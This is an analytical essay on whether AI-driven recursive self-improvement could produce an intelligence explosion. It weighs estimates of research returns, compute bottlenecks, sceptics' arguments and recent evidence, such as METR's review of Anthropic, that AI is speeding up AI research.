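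### When progress speeds up and when it fades

Economists have a simple model of the software loop in which AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Whenever software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, but ideas also get harder to find. The outcome depends on r, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles.

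If r is 1, doubling the total doubles efficiency. The next doubling of the total takes twice as much work, but there is also twice as much AI labour to do it, so it takes as long as the last one and efficiency grows exponentially. If r is 2, efficiency quadruples. With four times the labour to do twice the work, each doubling of the total takes half as long as the one before. If r is 0.5, efficiency rises only 1.4-fold, so each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the one before and progress slows. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last.

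Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that AI software has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07. He also collects earlier estimates. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden studied computer vision, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied both vision and language models. The last column below shows how long a millionfold gain would take if the first round lasted a year and r never changed:

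| Data | r | Range | Time for a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Erdil) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 127 years |
| Recent AI (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 13 years |
| Vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 7 years |
| Vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 6 years |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 2 years |

r would almost certainly change along the way, so these times are not forecasts. But they show how much depends on r, which nobody knows well. Four of the five ranges include values both above and below 1.

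The estimates may also be too high because research inputs other than staff grew too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites growth of about 3.3-fold a year for AI chips. If chips and staff each count for half of the research input, that input has grown about 2.8-fold a year, and Tadepalli's ratio drops from 1.07 to 0.9.

### The work left for people

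Tadepalli drops the simple model's assumption that AI can already do every part of the research. In his model, AI research consists of many tasks that can't easily replace one another, and AI can do a growing share of them. If AI writes all the code but only people can decide which experiments are worth running, the speed of their decisions soon limits the research. Automating more tasks isn't enough by itself, because a fixed number of chips must then be divided among them. An explosion requires AI both to become more efficient and to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough.

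Tadepalli uses tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to measure how quickly AI is taking over tasks. The tests measure a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. Since 2023 the longest time horizon has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do until then. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing.

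On these figures, AI is taking over tasks more than three times as fast as an explosion requires, but efficiency is growing only 7% faster than required. Tadepalli then varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, and 49% of 200,000 simulations ended in an explosion, though he warns that this share is not a probability. Efficiency was the weaker of the two factors in four-fifths of the simulations.

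The result for automation assumes that a task's length measures its difficulty. METR's 96 tasks are mostly software and research tasks with a clear test of success. An AI could learn to do two-week tasks of that kind and still be poor at choosing a research direction, which may take an experienced researcher only an afternoon.

### How far more researchers can replace more chips

Tadepalli also leaves out the computing that experiments use. Researchers have to train models to test an idea for a better training method, and AI companies spend heavily on such tests. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and other runs whose results OpenAI never released directly, and the rest went into final training runs.

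Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function. A common choice is one with constant elasticity of substitution, written here with equal weights:

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research output, K is computing power and L is research labour by people or AI, and all three start at 1. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. If K stays at 1, output approaches a ceiling of (½)^(1/ρ), which equals 2^(σ/(1−σ)). If σ is 0.5, output can never more than double, however much labour is added. If σ is ⅚ (about 0.83), the ceiling is 2⁵, or 32.

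| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No ceiling |

A ceiling rules out endless acceleration but can still allow a large burst of progress. At 32 times the old pace, a decade of research would take less than four months.

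*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers. It used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to that change by buying far more computing per researcher, the two inputs are easy to substitute for each other. On this reading of the data, the elasticity was 2.58.

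Whitfill and Wu then assumed that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest models. Those models have grown so quickly that each experiment has become more expensive, even though computing has become cheaper. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

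So the same 27 data points imply either that computing is hardly a bottleneck or that it is an absolute one, depending on what counts as an experiment, and they can't be used to tell which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing at each company, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute. If the true proportion changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues still described the evidence as inconclusive in September 2026.

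Other writers assume an elasticity of 1 but disagree about the weights. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7 in research generally, because labour makes up about 70% of research spending. For AI research, the analyst Ryan Greenblatt has suggested 0.55. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training AI models, which would suggest a weight of only 0.33. With these weights, a thousandfold increase in research labour would multiply output by 126, 45 or 10. By Whitfill and Wu's formula, an explosion on fixed chips would also need r to be above 1.4, 1.8 or 3, rather than just above 1. Only the central estimate of r for language models exceeds either of the first two thresholds, and no central estimate exceeds the third.

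AI could ease the bottleneck by learning more from each experiment. It might choose tests more carefully, stop bad runs sooner or predict the behaviour of large models from small ones. But some of the best methods, such as the transformer, show much of their advantage only at large scale.

### The sceptics' case

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers argues that runaway self-improvement is physically unrealistic. He thinks his rule that linear progress takes exponentially growing resources would also apply to a superintelligence. It might use its resources better than people do, but each new approach would soon reach diminishing returns. He therefore expects AI to fill gaps in what is already possible without setting off runaway self-improvement.

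Dettmers's own work on programs that fix software bugs is a good example of filling gaps. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he describes raising a small model's score on a standard test from 0% to 24%, close to what the much larger GPT-4o then scored. The model often miscopied the names of functions, so he had a program find the nearest real name, which raised the score to 7%. Repairing unfinished commands raised it to 14%, and similar fixes brought it to 24%. These gains needed hardly any computing, which counts against the idea that progress always requires exponential resources, although each fix gives only a one-time gain.

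Even if each step forward takes exponentially more research, AI can keep improving itself if the research it contributes grows just as fast. Using Epoch AI's index of model ability, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents arrived is 9% per point. The best models have been gaining 14 points a year. At that rate, a 9% gain per point makes research 3.3 times as productive over a year, while a 15% gain would make it 7 times as productive.

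By that estimate Dettmers is right for now, since AI isn't yet contributing enough to keep progress accelerating without more chips and people. But the estimate relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising, and Dettmers gives no reason why it should stay below 15%.

The philosopher David Thorstad gives a broader case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). His target is the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A claim that bold needs strong evidence, he argues, and the evidence on growth points the other way:

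- Good ideas become harder to find as a field matures.
- A single step that can't be made faster may hold back the whole process.
- Growth that continues for long enough runs into shortages of energy, materials and money.
- Large increases in computing power have often brought much smaller increases in ability. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly in a straight line while their computing power grew exponentially.

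Thorstad also examines two well-known defences of the singularity. David Chalmers relied on the premise that a more intelligent system is at least proportionally better at designing intelligent systems. Nick Bostrom argued that AI might be fairly easy to improve at around the human level. Thorstad replies that neither philosopher shows why his claim should stay true through repeated rounds of self-improvement.

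He is right that the burden of proof lies with those who predict an explosion, but the first objection is weaker than it looks. Moore's law is the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that sustaining it took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, or about four doublings of effort. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That makes r about 5, well above the threshold of 1. Under the growth model, Moore's law would have accelerated if the chips had done the research and factories had kept up.

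Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with a model that needs two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half of the computing and AI eliminates the computing needed for one, the model becomes only twice as efficient. They expect such bottlenecks to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then slows until AI becomes good at improving the remaining part.

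Cannell also compares AI to video games. Each new generation of hardware allowed games that the old machines couldn't run, and within a few years programmers had worked out most of what the new machines could do. If AI is similar, much of its software progress is catching up with new chips, and would slow down soon after the chips did. He also doubts that a radically better design remains to be found, because evolution and AI researchers both arrived at neural networks. The comparison with games doesn't fit the record of AI software perfectly, since by one measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the computing needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

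### How much room software has

Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software could increase effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude. They start from the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs in about 30 years of learning, and assume that a future GPT-6 would need 10²⁹ to train. If the two were about equally capable, the model would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than a person. They add 4 to 12 more because software could learn better than people, who spend little of their lives studying and often learn from poor material, and because evolution never searched for the best possible algorithm. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

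The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions:

- A training run of 10²⁹ FLOP would be 200 times as large as Grok 4's. If a run of Grok 4's size were enough for human ability, the gap would shrink from 5 orders of magnitude to 2.7, and the midpoint would fall to about 11.
- The lifetime figure could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, and Dettmers's much higher estimate for the brain would remove the gap altogether.
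- The range of 4 to 12 is a judgement about learning methods that nobody has yet invented.

Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note and say they are not very confident in it. But software would still have a lot of room left if the possible gain were three orders of magnitude instead of 13, because three would equal 17 years of improvement in chips at the recent rate of 49% a year.

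For hardware, they allow two orders of magnitude for ordinary chips and six for chips near the Landauer limit, then five more for building as many chips as solar power on Earth could run. With software, the total is 24 orders of magnitude, or 33 if machines in space captured all of the Sun's output. The figure for production on Earth combines a hundredfold increase in AI's share of the world's electricity, from 0.1–0.3%, with a 3,000-fold increase in energy from solar power. AI has already used up part of the first increase since they wrote, and the second would mean capturing a large part of the sunlight that reaches the ground.

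These totals describe how far an explosion could go if one happened. They don't determine r, because a field can have enormous room for improvement and researchers may still take centuries to use it.

### AI in AI research

Google DeepMind provided some of the first clear measurements of AI improving its own tools. In May 2025 it announced AlphaEvolve, which improves programs in the same way as OpenEvolve, the tool Oratomic used. AlphaEvolve sped up an important step in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. It also found a better way to assign jobs to computers in Google's data centres, which freed up 0.7% of the company's computing power.

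At Google's scale, a 1% saving is worth a lot of money. But it is a small self-improvement, since halving the training time would take 69 such savings in a row. The chips' peak speed also sets a low limit on how much this kind of work can achieve.

Google has used an AI system called AlphaChip to arrange the parts of several generations of its AI chips. For Trillium, announced in 2024, Google reported that AlphaChip's layouts needed about 6% less wire than those of human experts. Other researchers have disputed how much the original method outperformed existing tools. AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a later chip. These gains are small compared with the improvement from one generation of chips to the next, and they take years to reach data centres.

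Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this could make a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive if coding used to take half of their time and nothing else became faster. The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 after allowing for AI helping least with the most important code, and to about 2 if AI also uses nearly twice as many lines for the same job.

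The company speeds up less than its researchers, because it also needs computing for experiments. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make research 1.8 times as fast. Kwa notes that some colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. An earlier forum post, *My picture of the present in AI*, estimated an overall speedup of only about 1.15 times.

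METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. In its November 5 report, METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it. If 80% is right, AI alone has made progress 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast, close to Kwa's figure.

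Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR rightly treated this as very weak evidence. In a controlled trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

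The doubling is also uncertain. METR measured it on tasks with clear right answers, where AI improves fastest, and the years it used for comparison may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions. By his summary, one of them was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

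METR found no sign that algorithms, computing or data would be a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the investigation and it has little confidence in the conclusion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

The doubled rate of progress is strong evidence that the software loop has begun to work, but it isn't evidence that the loop can sustain itself on fixed hardware, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout. Kwa estimates that computing power is tripling every year. By Greenblatt's weights, that growth increases research input 1.6-fold a year even if AI gives no extra help. If computing power stayed fixed, doubling the speed of research would take 3.5 times as much labour, and quadrupling it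 would take 12 times as much.

### Patel and Erdil

In a video essay on November 13, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was "only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months away". Buntz reports the remark in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*. Patel also expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind.

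Ege Erdil, who worked on the chess estimate of r and later co-founded the company Mechanize, expects a longer wait. In a debate Patel published on November 27, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. His timeline had also shortened considerably. When he and his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu spoke to Patel in April 2025, Erdil thought AGI was about three decades off. Besiroglu compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", since mechanical power was only one of many things that had to improve together.

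Patel's comparison with mathematics works best for the parts of AI research that a computer can check as easily as Lean checks a proof, such as making a program run faster. A new training method may need weeks on thousands of chips before anyone knows whether it works, and faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait. If small experiments are a good enough guide to large ones, that wait matters much less, and Patel's dates become easier to believe than Erdil's.
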